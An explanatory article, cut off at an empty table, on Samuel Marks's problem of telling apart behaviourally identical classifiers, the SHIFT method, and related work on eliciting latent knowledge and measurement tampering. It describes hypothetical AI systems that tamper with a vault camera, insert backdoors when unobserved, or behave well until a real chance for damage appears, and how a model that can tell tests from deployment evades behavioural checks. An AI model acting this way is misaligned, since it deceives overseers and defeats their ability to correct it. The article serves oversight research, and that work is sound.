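# Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers: Samuel Marks's model problem for interpretability-based oversight

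## Two classifiers with the same answers and different reasons

Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers (DBIC) is a test problem for interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to understand the computation inside neural networks. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In DBIC, a researcher has two classifiers that agree on every example whose answer the researcher can check. One does the intended task, while the other does something else that has so far given the same answers. The researcher has to work out which is which from their internals. Samuel Marks, who now leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the problem in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum dated 18 April 2024. The post built on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a March 2024 preprint in which Marks and coauthors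 introduced SHIFT, a method for a simple case of the problem.

In the simple case, the task is to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. Every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a rule that looks at profession scores 100% on these data, and so does a rule that answers "professor" for any man and "nurse" for any woman. Seeing the difference requires a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The profession rule still scores 100% on that set, but the gender rule gets only the male professors and female nurses right, so it scores 50%, no better than chance.

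In this example the classifiers are built on a language model, a neural network that predicts text. As the model reads a biography, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher can turn the model into a classifier by adding a linear classification head, which multiplies each number in one layer's activations by a weight, adds up the results and answers "professor" if the sum is high enough. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels. The activations carry information about gender as well as profession, and weights that pick up either one will fit the training data perfectly. Profession is the intended signal, while gender is a spurious cue, which matches the labels only because of how someone put the data together. The examples on which profession and gender give the same answer form the ambiguous set, and no quantity of labels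 from that set can distinguish a classifier that uses profession from one that uses gender.

### Why look inside

Marks came to the nurse and professor problem from a general worry about how developers train AI systems. Training selects for models that score well. If only good models could reach the top scores, developers would have a strong reason to expect good models. But the score tends to resemble a human evaluator's approval, which a model can win without being good.

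A sycophantic reward hacker does what looks good to its overseer even when the overseer would want something different. If the overseer judges a diamond-guarding AI by whether the diamond still appears on the vault camera, the AI might tamper with the camera to hide a theft. A situationally aware schemer behaves well only when it expects someone to catch bad behavior. It might write clean code before an audit and insert backdoors at other times. Both could score at least as well as a good model. Marks offered them as counterexamples in principle, without claiming that either had appeared or was likely to, but personally estimated a 5–10% chance of existential risk from sycophantic reward hackers. Ruling such models out requires an argument that training would not produce them despite their high scores, and Marks found the existing arguments far from conclusive.

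The usual way to tell a good model from a bad one is to get them to produce different outputs and then decide which output is better. Much research is about how to make that decision. For example, two models might debate so that a judge can use the transcript, or a model might break its work into steps that a person can verify. Marks thought these approaches promising but set them aside by assuming, pessimistically, that the overseer cannot distinguish the models by their outputs at all. The overseer then has only the models' internal processing to go on. Marks uses the term "cognition-based oversight" for judging models by whether that processing is the intended kind.

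The pessimistic assumption is hard to state precisely for chatbots. Two chatbots almost never write identical text, so the assumption is about how well an overseer can judge the differences. Classifiers avoid this problem because they choose from a short list of labels, so two of them can agree exactly. Marks expected most of the technical difficulty to remain in this simpler setting. Marks later wrote that in practice an overseer should probably aim only to check that a model does not succeed for egregiously wrong reasons, which is easier than confirming that its reasons are right.

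The post's subtitle presents DBIC as a problem for "scalable oversight", and a commenter who otherwise liked the research direction objected to the term. Researchers normally use it for the problem of judging hard-to-evaluate actions in a particular episode, not for whether the same model would misbehave in some other episode. The commenter wrote that, under Marks's wider usage, solving scalable oversight would solve the whole safety problem. Marks mostly agreed, conceded that the post's usage differed even from how Marks normally used the term, and edited the body of the post but kept the title. Marks still defended the connection because a solution to DBIC could yield classifiers for specific kinds of bad output, or point reviewers to the episodes that deserve closer scrutiny, and both would count as scalable oversight in the ordinary sense. Marks added that the agenda was meant mainly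 for reward hacking rather than scheming, though scheming also fits the formal setting.

### The problem stated exactly

An instance of DBIC consists of:

- A classification task described in natural language, such as "tell professors from nurses". The description implicitly fixes a distribution D of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label.
- Two classifiers, C1 and C2. One performs the intended task, at least approximately, and is the more accurate of the two on D. The other performs a different task, possibly a closely related one.
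- An ambiguous subdistribution D_a of D, on which C1(x) = C2(x) for every input x.

The goal is to determine which classifier is more accurate on D, given samples only from D_a. The solver may inspect both classifiers' activations on inputs from D_a, but may not use disambiguating labels, meaning labeled pairs (x, y) for which C1(x) ≠ C2(x).

A little arithmetic shows what this rule takes away. Write p for the share of D that lies in D_a, and "rest" for everything outside it. The two classifiers have equal accuracy on D_a, so

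accuracy on D of C1 − accuracy on D of C2 = (1 − p) × (accuracy on rest of C1 − accuracy on rest of C2).

When D is the balanced set of biographies, p is one half. On the other half, the female professors and male nurses, the profession rule is 100% accurate and the gender rule is 0% accurate. Over all of D, their accuracies are 100% and 50%. This difference of one half comes entirely from examples for which the solver has no labels.

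The definition ranks the classifiers by accuracy, which is a fact about behavior, though the permitted evidence is internal. This fits Marks's general view that how a network works matters because of what the network will eventually do. Marks notes that most people would rather have a diagnosis from an AI doctor that is right 99% of the time than from one that is fully interpretable but right 95% of the time.

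The two versions of the problem differ in which unlabeled data the solver may see. Both allow general text, including the underlying language model's training corpus. In hard DBIC, the solver sees no task inputs from outside D_a. In relaxed DBIC, the solver may see such inputs but not their labels, and so could watch C1 and C2 disagree about a female professor's biography without being told which is correct. Withholding the labels is artificial for biographies, which any reader could label, but it stands in for tasks where nobody can supply the label. Marks preferred progress on the hard version because he was unsure that overseers would have many inputs that reveal such disagreements. The boundary between the versions is somewhat blurred, because a large corpus of general text will contain biographies of female professors whether or not anyone picks them out as task inputs.

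Marks had two more serious instances in mind. One is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows instead of what a human evaluator would believe. The other is measurement tampering, in which a system makes the measurements look good without bringing about what they are meant to measure, as with the vault camera. In both, as in the biographies, some rule for assigning labels matches the truth on the easy cases but is systematically wrong on others.

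One possible way around the problem is to produce several candidate classifiers and keep the best. DivDis, a method that another commenter raised under the post, produces such candidates by giving one network several classification heads. Each head has to fit the labeled data, while an extra term in the training objective pushes the heads to disagree with each other on unlabeled data. Applied to the biographies, DivDis would ideally produce one head that tracks profession and another that tracks gender. This requires unlabeled inputs on which the two signals differ, so the method applies at best to the relaxed version of the problem.

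At the end of training, the user has two heads with the same score on the ambiguous set, which is an instance of DBIC. DivDis chooses between them by testing them on labeled validation data, which DBIC does not allow. Even with those labels, the results vary. The commenter cited 97% accuracy on the unlabeled part of one dataset, human_hair, and 64% on another, human_age. The commenter also suggested using DivDis to sort a model's internal features into a gender group and a profession group. This might reduce the manual work, but somebody would still have to look at the two groups and say which one belongs to the task.

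### Whether behavior can decide

In DBIC, the two classifiers are indistinguishable on the permitted data by construction. Much of the case for studying the problem depends on whether real overseers will ever be in that position.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gave a formal account for models that interact with an evaluator. The evaluator runs a finite test E and observes the model only on a finite set of interaction histories, H_E. Each hypothesis θ about the model's underlying alignment fixes a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability that the model takes action a after history h, given a signal z. The signal is anything the model can observe that correlates with the test, such as a typical style of prompt. The model need not recognize the test as a test. The theorem has three assumptions:

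1. The evaluator sees behavior only on H_E.
2. The space of hypotheses includes some whose policies depend on z.
3. There are two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, whose policies coincide on H_E and diverge elsewhere.

Therefore, no behavioral test that induces E can distinguish θ from θ′. The probability of an observed history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's responses, averaged over the signal. If the two policies respond identically on H_E for every value of the signal that can occur there, these products are equal, so every possible dataset has the same probability under both hypotheses. No decision rule can then do better than chance, however much data the test produces.

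The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, which supplies a pair of models that the test cannot separate. The theorem makes the pessimistic premise precise, but it does not estimate how often training produces such a pair. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional limit and explicitly not as a universal impossibility result. Inductive biases, the tendencies of a training process that shape behavior on untested inputs, could rule out such a pair.

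The same paper contains a bound that is more encouraging for behavioral testing. Let R record whether the model is under evaluation or in deployment, with equal odds, and let Z be everything the model can observe. If I(Z; R) is the information that Z carries about R, and V is the total variation distance between the model's behavior in the two settings (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions), then V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)). When I(Z; R) is 0.02 nats, the natural unit of information, V is at most 0.2, so a model that can barely tell tests from real use must behave similarly in both. If the model can always tell, I(Z; R) is about 0.69 nats and the bound rises above 1, which rules out no difference in behavior. This is the case for the biographies if we treat the ambiguous set as the test, because a text about a female professor is visibly unlike anything in that set. That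 difference is enough for the gender rule to misclassify the text.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that restoring verifiability would require information beyond a model's inputs and outputs. The theorem does not establish that information about the model's internals would be enough. Marks is optimistic because two models with the same behavior can depend on different things. A model that behaves well only under observation has to represent whether it is being observed, and changing that representation would change its behavior. An interpretability tool could look for this dependence, which an honest model lacks.

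A more practical objection came up in 2025, in the comments on a Google DeepMind post about disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that SHIFT also uses. Marks wrote that perhaps 35% of the expected value of interpretability lies in finding problems nobody anticipated, and that most of the value lies in overseeing a model's cognition without data that isolate the unwanted part. Marks argued that in some settings the structure of the problem makes such data very difficult to get. Another participant replied that such cases seemed unlikely to arise in practice, reasoning that interpretability takes a lot of effort and that researchers who put a comparable amount into creating the missing data would probably succeed.

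Marks concedes much of this. As a heuristic, Marks holds that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary training methods on problems that people can easily provoke and observe in a model's behavior. If developers can collect the relevant inputs and tell good responses from bad, they can train on them. Marks thinks this applies to most work on steering models, resisting jailbreaks and building accurate classifiers. Even where data or oversight falls short, Marks advises that people outside a research setting should usually try to improve it before turning to interpretability.

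The disagreement is therefore about how many important problems fall outside the heuristic, and Marks has since suggested some. Suppose that all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from hospital A and all the clear ones from hospital B. A classifier may learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Fixing the data might require moving sick patients between hospitals, at great expense. The objection seems strong to me here, because the obstacle is money and an interpretability project costs money too.

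Spending more money helps less with a model that fakes good behavior until it is certain of a chance to do serious damage. Developers can stage such chances, but the model may wait for evidence that a chance is real, of a kind that is nearly impossible to fake. The traditional example, which Marks mentions, is the factorization of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. Whether developers could stage a convincing enough chance is an empirical question, and by the bound above they would have to hide almost every trace of the test.

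The missing-data objection is weakest for a model that tells people what it thinks they already believe. An overseer can collect any number of questions on which this model and an honest one would answer differently, but by assumption the overseer cannot tell which answer is true, so collecting more questions does not provide the correct labels.

*Correction to the X-ray paragraph: its last sentence came out garbled and should read, "Here the objection is strong, because the obstacle is money, and an interpretability project costs money too."*

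## SHIFT, a method for a simple case

SHIFT lets a person look at the signals a classifier uses, decide which have nothing to do with the task, and switch those off. The person does not need to know the unwanted signal in advance or have any labeled examples where that signal gives the wrong answer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) expands the name as "Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming" in the introduction and as "Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming" where it describes the method.

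### Finding the features that matter

The obvious units to inspect are neurons, which here means the individual numbers in a model's activations. But a neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. For a list of activations x, it gives

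x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length 1. The number fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on this input. It is never negative and is zero for most features. The bias b is the same for every input, and the error ε(x) is what the features fail to reproduce. Training penalizes both large errors and large feature activations, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each input with few features. Training doesn't specify which concepts to find, but many of the resulting features make sense to a person. For example, one might be active only on female names.

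Marks and colleagues used two open language models, the very small Pythia-70M and Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. They trained their own SAEs for Pythia on about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large text collection, and used ready-made ones for Gemma. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported in the preprint, which covered only Pythia, that the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance in activations. SHIFT leaves the error term in place, so an unwanted signal there would escape inspection.

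The next step is to measure how much the classifier depends on each feature. Let m(x) be the classifier's loss on a biography, −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability it gives to the correct label y. The indirect effect of switching off feature i is

IEᵢ(x) = m(x | do(fᵢ = 0)) − m(x)

Here "do" means setting the feature's activation to zero and letting the rest of the computation run. A positive effect means the classifier is less confident in the right label without the feature.

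Rerunning the model once for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients:

IEᵢ(x) ≈ −fᵢ(x) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

If a feature has activation 2 and the gradient is −0.3, the estimated effect of removing it is +0.6. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the features. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the feature goes from its actual value to zero. Marks and colleagues found that it understated some effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between the two values, a method known as integrated gradients.

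With these tools, SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate each feature's average effect on the ambiguous set and keep the features above a threshold.
2. Have a person inspect each of them, using the texts on which it is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to predict, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting their activations to zero on every input.
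4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the ambiguous set with those features still off.

### The biographies experiment

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. For each of two language models, they averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens in a biography and trained a linear head on the averages, using only male professors and female nurses. Both classifiers learned mostly gender. On the balanced set, the Pythia classifier's predictions matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%.

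The first step left 67 features for Pythia, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, and 46 for Gemma, of which they judged 43 irrelevant. For example, they ablated a feature that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept one that was active on "RN" and "nurse". On Gemma they also set aside features that are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text. They could not interpret these features and did not ablate them, though such features can strongly affect the model's output.

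The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in percent. "Worst group" is profession accuracy on whichever of the four groups fared worst.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
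| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with the correct profession labels. SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's overall accuracy on both models without using any of those labels. Retraining could easily have made the classifier rely on gender again, because gender predicts every label in the ambiguous set. Gender accuracy stayed near 50%, so the ablation had evidently removed most of the gender information that the head could use.

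Ablation on its own worked much less well for Gemma, and a calculation from the published table shows where the damage fell. Call A the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, where the two labels agree. On the other half of the balanced set, every answer is right about either profession or gender but never both, so the two accuracies there add up to 1. Averaging over the four equal groups gives

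profession accuracy + gender accuracy = A + 0.5

For the Gemma classifier, A starts at 99.6%, falls to 77.5% after ablation, and recovers to 97.4% with retraining. The ablated classifier therefore failed on many easy cases that the original got right. Its gender accuracy of 51.5% doesn't show that the ablation cleanly removed gender, because a coin flip would also score about 50%. The ablation still helped where the labels disagree. By the same arithmetic, profession accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose from 35.8% to 74.5%, and then to 92.6% with retraining. Ablation lowered A less for Pythia, from 99.3% to 92.5%.

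Both skylines use the balanced set's labels, which SHIFT does not. For the feature skyline, the researchers used these labels to find the features most responsible for gender accuracy, then ablated the same number as in SHIFT. SHIFT, which relies on human judgment instead, did as well as this skyline on Pythia and 4.8 percentage points worse on Gemma. The neuron skyline applies the same procedure to neurons and performs much worse, because the neurons that carry information about gender also help predict profession. The researchers gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. In a separate test on Pythia, human raters scored the most influential features in the biographies task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, against 36.0 for the most influential neurons.

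Concept bottleneck probing is a stronger alternative to SHIFT. The researchers listed 20 words related to the task, such as "patient", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation". They measured how similar each biography's activations were to the model's representation of each word, and trained a classifier on those similarities alone. On Gemma this reached 90.2%, compared with 76.0% for SHIFT before retraining and 95.0% after. The method needs no autoencoder and no labels from outside the ambiguous set. But it builds a new classifier from concepts a person has approved, so it does not meet DBIC's goal of finding out what an existing classifier depends on.

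In the Gemma experiment, many layers gave equally accurate classifiers on the ambiguous set, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to choose the layer whose classifier generalized worst. They disclosed this and explained that they wanted the most room for improvement. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether SHIFT can repair a classifier, but a poor guide to how often a classifier on Gemma would learn gender.

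### Objections to the demonstration

Strictly speaking, the experiment did not pose the DBIC problem, because it had one classifier to judge instead of two. Marks acknowledged this in the 2024 post and suggested adapting the method by inspecting the influential features of both classifiers and preferring the one with fewer suspicious features. Marks expected the lack of a good classifier for comparison to make the task harder. That is plausible when 55 of 67 features look wrong. But the experiment did not test the counting rule, which could favor the worse classifier if that one relied heavily on a single bad feature while the other relied slightly on several.

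A commenter under the post questioned whether SHIFT had solved the hard version of DBIC, which rules out task inputs from outside the ambiguous set. The researchers had trained the autoencoders on the Pile and interpreted features by looking at general text, which probably includes such inputs. The commenter thought this brought SHIFT closer to the relaxed version. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have been enough to interpret the features. A feature that is active only on female pronouns would also appear that way in those biographies. In principle, it might respond to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks called that "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". He allowed that such alternatives could be harder to rule out with larger models and subtler behavior.

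The reply seems right for pronouns, but it is a prediction. An experiment could check it by showing the judges only ambiguous biographies. The reply also addresses only how features are interpreted, not how the autoencoders were trained. They learned to separate gender from profession on text where the two are not perfectly correlated.

The most damaging objection is that the task was too easy. Tim Hua (2025), in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, found that ten of the 55 ablated Pythia features were in the embedding, which assigns a vector to each token before any layer combines it with its neighbors. Those ten features can therefore represent only individual tokens. Ablating them alone gave 85.6% profession accuracy, close to the 88.5% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84%, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 76% to 58.5%.

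Hua then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data and trained a linear classifier on layer 1 of Pythia, without using autoencoders. It reached 93.7% accuracy, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion reached only 86.5%, and someone without balanced data would need some other reason to choose layer 1. Still, a few minutes of text editing had roughly matched SHIFT. Hua concluded that the dataset was a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT was a bad method, and proposed trying it on classifiers that detect deception or on reward models that favor flattery.

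Marks accepted the main criticism in a comment under Hua's post. Marks thought the test still showed that SHIFT works as intended, because the ablations could have left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the shortcut but did not. Word deletion, however, refuted the claim that SHIFT beats simpler methods. Marks also rejected the defense that SHIFT would presumably still work where word deletion fails, since SHIFT might have succeeded only because it amounted to word deletion, in which case both would fail together. Marks called the results without embedding features, including those on Gemma, "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally.

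SHIFT's remaining advantage over deleting gendered words is that it can reveal a correlation nobody has noticed, while deletion requires somebody to suspect gender. This matters more for DBIC than a point or two of accuracy, because the solver has to find out what is wrong with a classifier. But the experiment on biographies cannot establish this advantage either, because the researchers built the gender correlation into the data themselves.

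### From method to benchmark

By the time of Hua's post, other researchers were already using SHIFT to compare autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It saw five texts on which a feature was active and five tokens that the feature promoted, and rated how closely the feature was related to each concept. Its agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They scored each autoencoder by

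(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

A score of 1 means ablation closed the whole gap to the oracle. Using the profession accuracies in the table above, we calculate that SHIFT without retraining scores 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma.

Better SAEs made the task easier. Marks and colleagues had needed SAEs at many points in Pythia, but Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% with a single TopK SAE, a type that keeps only a fixed number of the largest feature activations for each input. Because this SAE was applied to layer 4, the result did not depend on ablating embedding features, although features in later layers may still track the same gendered words.

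Their Gemma classifiers also learned a different signal, relying more on profession than gender. On the same two professions and the same kind of biased data, they scored 86% for profession and 64% for gender on balanced data. With a larger training batch, gender accuracy fell below 55%. To get a useful test, the researchers had to reverse the task, ablating profession to improve gender classification. Whether a classifier picks up the unintended signal can thus depend on training details unrelated to the labels, such as batch size.

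*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for autoencoders, includes this measure under the name "spurious correlation removal". *Aligned Training* (2026) uses it to show that a new training method separates concepts more cleanly than the standard one. The score depends strongly on how many features the tester ablates. In sample results from *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it was about 0.1 with 2 features and between 0.40 and 0.53 with 100, then fell to about 0.33 with 500, presumably because the larger ablation also removed useful information.

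Karvonen and colleagues found that they could replace the language-model judge with a classifier trained on the unwanted signal and use it to choose features. This is fast and gives similar scores, but it requires labels for the signal, which assumes that someone has already identified it. The benchmark then measures whether an autoencoder separates two known concepts, so a good score does not mean that DBIC has been solved.

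### Harder data

Karvonen and colleagues also tried Amazon reviews, where the two signals were the product category and whether the review was positive. They again used autoencoders to remove the unwanted signal from Gemma classifiers. Marks suggested comparing SHIFT with word deletion on this dataset, since no short list of words captures whether a review is positive.

Results on naturally shifted data were less encouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers on a handful of SAE features and found that they generalized poorly to data unlike the training set. To test whether spurious features were responsible, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model rank the features by how spurious their descriptions sounded, then removed the ones ranked most spurious. They concluded that spurious correlations were not the main reason for the failures. A feature can be relevant to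 the task and still respond unreliably to new kinds of text, and SHIFT's relevance judgment would not catch that.

Other researchers have kept the judging step but replaced the autoencoder. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses 4,096 directions from the weights of CLIP, a model that links images and text. The task is to classify birds by type when each type tends to appear against a particular background. GPT-5-mini rated each direction from 1 to 5 for its connection to background or location, and the researchers switched off every direction rated 3 or higher. This scales well, but GPT-5-mini was told which cue to look for. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to discovering the cue. Its method looks for the dominant directions in the change that further training makes to a model's weights, and these provably reveal the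 spurious factor under certain assumptions. A person still has to inspect the directions and decide which ones to remove.

A study of a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, suggests that this decision can be difficult. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether ablating SAE features could reduce stereotypes about professions without removing the model's ability to recognize the gender or race associated with a name. They chose features automatically, by their estimated effect on the model's answers or by their correlation with demographic labels. They measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution, which was an even split for gender and race and US labor statistics for education.

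Ablating the features with the largest effects on gender recognition reduced gender bias by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition. For race, the same approach reduced bias by 34.2% but lowered name accuracy by 2.1%. For education, it increased bias by 75.5%, as the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" almost regardless of the profession. Choosing features by correlation rather than effect size reduced education bias by about 31%.

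Most of the influential features were active on formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language rather than on demographics. Shan and Mueller interpret these features as proxies for stereotypes about competence. Deleting gendered words would not remove such proxies. A person applying SHIFT might also miss them, because a feature for academic language looks like something a classifier should use to recognize a professor.

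## Harder cases: truth and tampered measurements

Marks's two more serious instances of DBIC are eliciting latent knowledge and measurement tampering. In both, the unintended signal is much closer to the intended one than gender is to profession.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One neural network, the predictor, receives a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show afterwards. If a thief swaps the diamond for a picture of it, the predicted video will look fine to a human viewer. The predictor may still represent the theft internally, because working out what happens in the room is a good way to predict the video.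 A second network, the reporter, takes the predictor's activations as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

Developers can label training examples only where people can tell what happened, and two kinds of reporter fit those labels equally well. An honest reporter gives the answer that the predictor's knowledge supports. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. The two reporters agree wherever people judge correctly but differ when something fools the viewer, and then nobody can supply the right label.

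Marks wrote ELK and measurement tampering as instances of DBIC, shown here beside the biographies:

| | Biographies | ELK | Measurement tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x in D | A biography | A factual statement | Information about a situation, plus a measurement m |
| Correct label y | Profession | Whether the statement is true | Whether the outcome really occurred |
| Ambiguous set D_a | Male professors, female nurses | Statements that smart people judge reliably, such as "Paris is the capital of France" | Cases where m = y |
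| Intended classifier C1 | Goes by profession | Best guess of a model smarter than any human | Best guess about y |
| Unintended classifier C2 | Goes by gender | Best guess of a smart human | Repeats m |

In the vault example, m is whether the diamond appears on camera and y is whether it is still in the vault. A hard statement for ELK might be that no input makes a certain program return a harmful output.

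Marks treats both as cases of easy-to-hard shift, in which the unintended rule reliably matches the truth only on the easier inputs.

### Whether features are easier to judge than behavior

SHIFT relies on a person to inspect the features behind a classifier's answers. Assuming for the sake of argument that autoencoders capture all the important computation, Marks predicted that the search for influential features would mostly work on ELK but that the inspection would fail completely. C2 might use a feature for "true according to smart humans" where C1 uses a feature for "true". On easy statements, the same texts activate both features. On hard statements, different texts activate them, but a person would have to know which statements are true to tell which feature tracks the truth.

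The human-belief feature would match the inspector's own judgment everywhere, while the truth feature would sometimes look mistaken. Even if the inspector treats perfect agreement as a warning sign, disagreement doesn't identify the truth feature, because a feature can also disagree with people when it is noisy or tracks something else. Choosing between the two features is therefore as hard as choosing between the two classifiers.

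The general argument is that a feature's activation is a function of the input, just as a classifier's answer is. If a person looks only at what activates a feature and what it promotes, the feature is just another behavior they have to judge. Marks thought this argument was exactly right for ELK but did not prove the general case, because the gender features had been easy to recognize.

Gender and profession are easier to separate than truth and human belief because they can appear in different words. A classifier gives one answer per biography, but a feature has a separate activation at each token, so a person can tell a gender feature that responds to "she" from a profession feature that responds to "nurse" within a single biography. This works even though gender and profession coincide across the whole ambiguous set. Truth and human belief are both properties of a whole statement, and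 no word in "Paris is the capital of France" relates to only one of them. Splitting a computation into features therefore helps most when the unintended signal has recognizable parts of its own.

A commenter under Marks's post suggested that a human-belief classifier might have a feature for how smart the questioner is. It would be a red flag if this feature influenced which answer the model gave, not just how the model phrased it. Checking for this could expose a model that tailors its answers to its audience. It would probably miss a classifier that always imitates the same well-informed human, because that doesn't require assessing the questioner. The check also requires tracing what the feature does later in the network, to separate its effect on the answer from its effect on the phrasing.

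Marks proposed studying features in roughly this way, by their role in circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another to produce a behavior. A feature for human belief might, for example, depend on features for common misconceptions that a truth feature would not depend on. Marks and colleagues had already catalogued thousands of circuits for automatically discovered behaviors. Marks called the catalog "pretty slapdash" because some of the behaviors did not seem real and nobody had a good way to assess its quality. It was still unclear whether knowing all the circuits a feature belongs to helps a person understand it.

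The other proposal was to look for settings where bad reasoning is easy to spot. Marks's best candidate was measurement tampering, because a classifier that reports what the camera shows must always depend on its representation of the camera. Marks thought any useful interpretability tool should detect that dependence. However, an honest classifier may also use camera footage as evidence, so finding a camera feature somewhere in the network proves little. Stronger evidence would be an answer that follows the camera even when other parts of the network represent the diamond as gone.

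### Whether a way to tell them apart must exist

ARC has pursued a strategy that does not require anyone to interpret features. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using training data without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond, then checking on each new input whether that reason still applies. This works only if an efficient algorithm can distinguish the normal mechanism from a different one that produces the same result. Christiano examined that assumption in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using an example from number theory.

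The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random a smaller than n and passes n if

aⁿ mod n = a

A number n passes the test for a if aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, and so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

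Passing the test corresponds to the cameras showing a diamond, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. If someone uses the test to search for a prime with another property that is rare among primes and common among composites, the search may well return a Carmichael number. In the same way, an AI that searches for actions after which the cameras show a diamond may find a way to tamper with the cameras.

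For prime numbers, the Rabin–Miller test is a discriminator. It uses the fact that, modulo a prime, 1 has no square roots except 1 and −1. Since 67² = 4489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is another square root of 1 modulo 561, so 561 cannot be prime. But there is no obvious automatic way to get from the Fermat test to the Rabin–Miller test, and mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s. A training process might similarly find a predictor that works but never find the discriminator that would reveal tampering.

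Christiano knew of no function that has two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible circuit, and the lack of counterexamples is weak evidence as long as nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

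If no efficient discriminator exists, interpretability fails, as does any other method that relies on recognizing tampering. Interpretability can help when a discriminator exists but developers lack a training signal to produce it. ARC also considers fallbacks, such as making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task.

DBIC assumes that this worst case does not occur. One of the two classifiers, C1, is approximately right by definition, so whenever it rejects a case that the other accepts, it has in effect detected the error. The solver only has to recognize which classifier is C1. With ELK, Marks worries that even this may be too hard, while Christiano worries that developers may never have a C1 to recognize.

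### A benchmark for tampering

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, built a test for the tampering problem the year before Marks's post. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) divides each of four datasets in two. In the trusted set, every measurement matches the truth. The untrusted set is broader and harder, and its measurements are sometimes wrong. The developer of a detector sees the measurements for both sets but no true labels for the untrusted one.

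| Dataset | Measurements | Truth to detect | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
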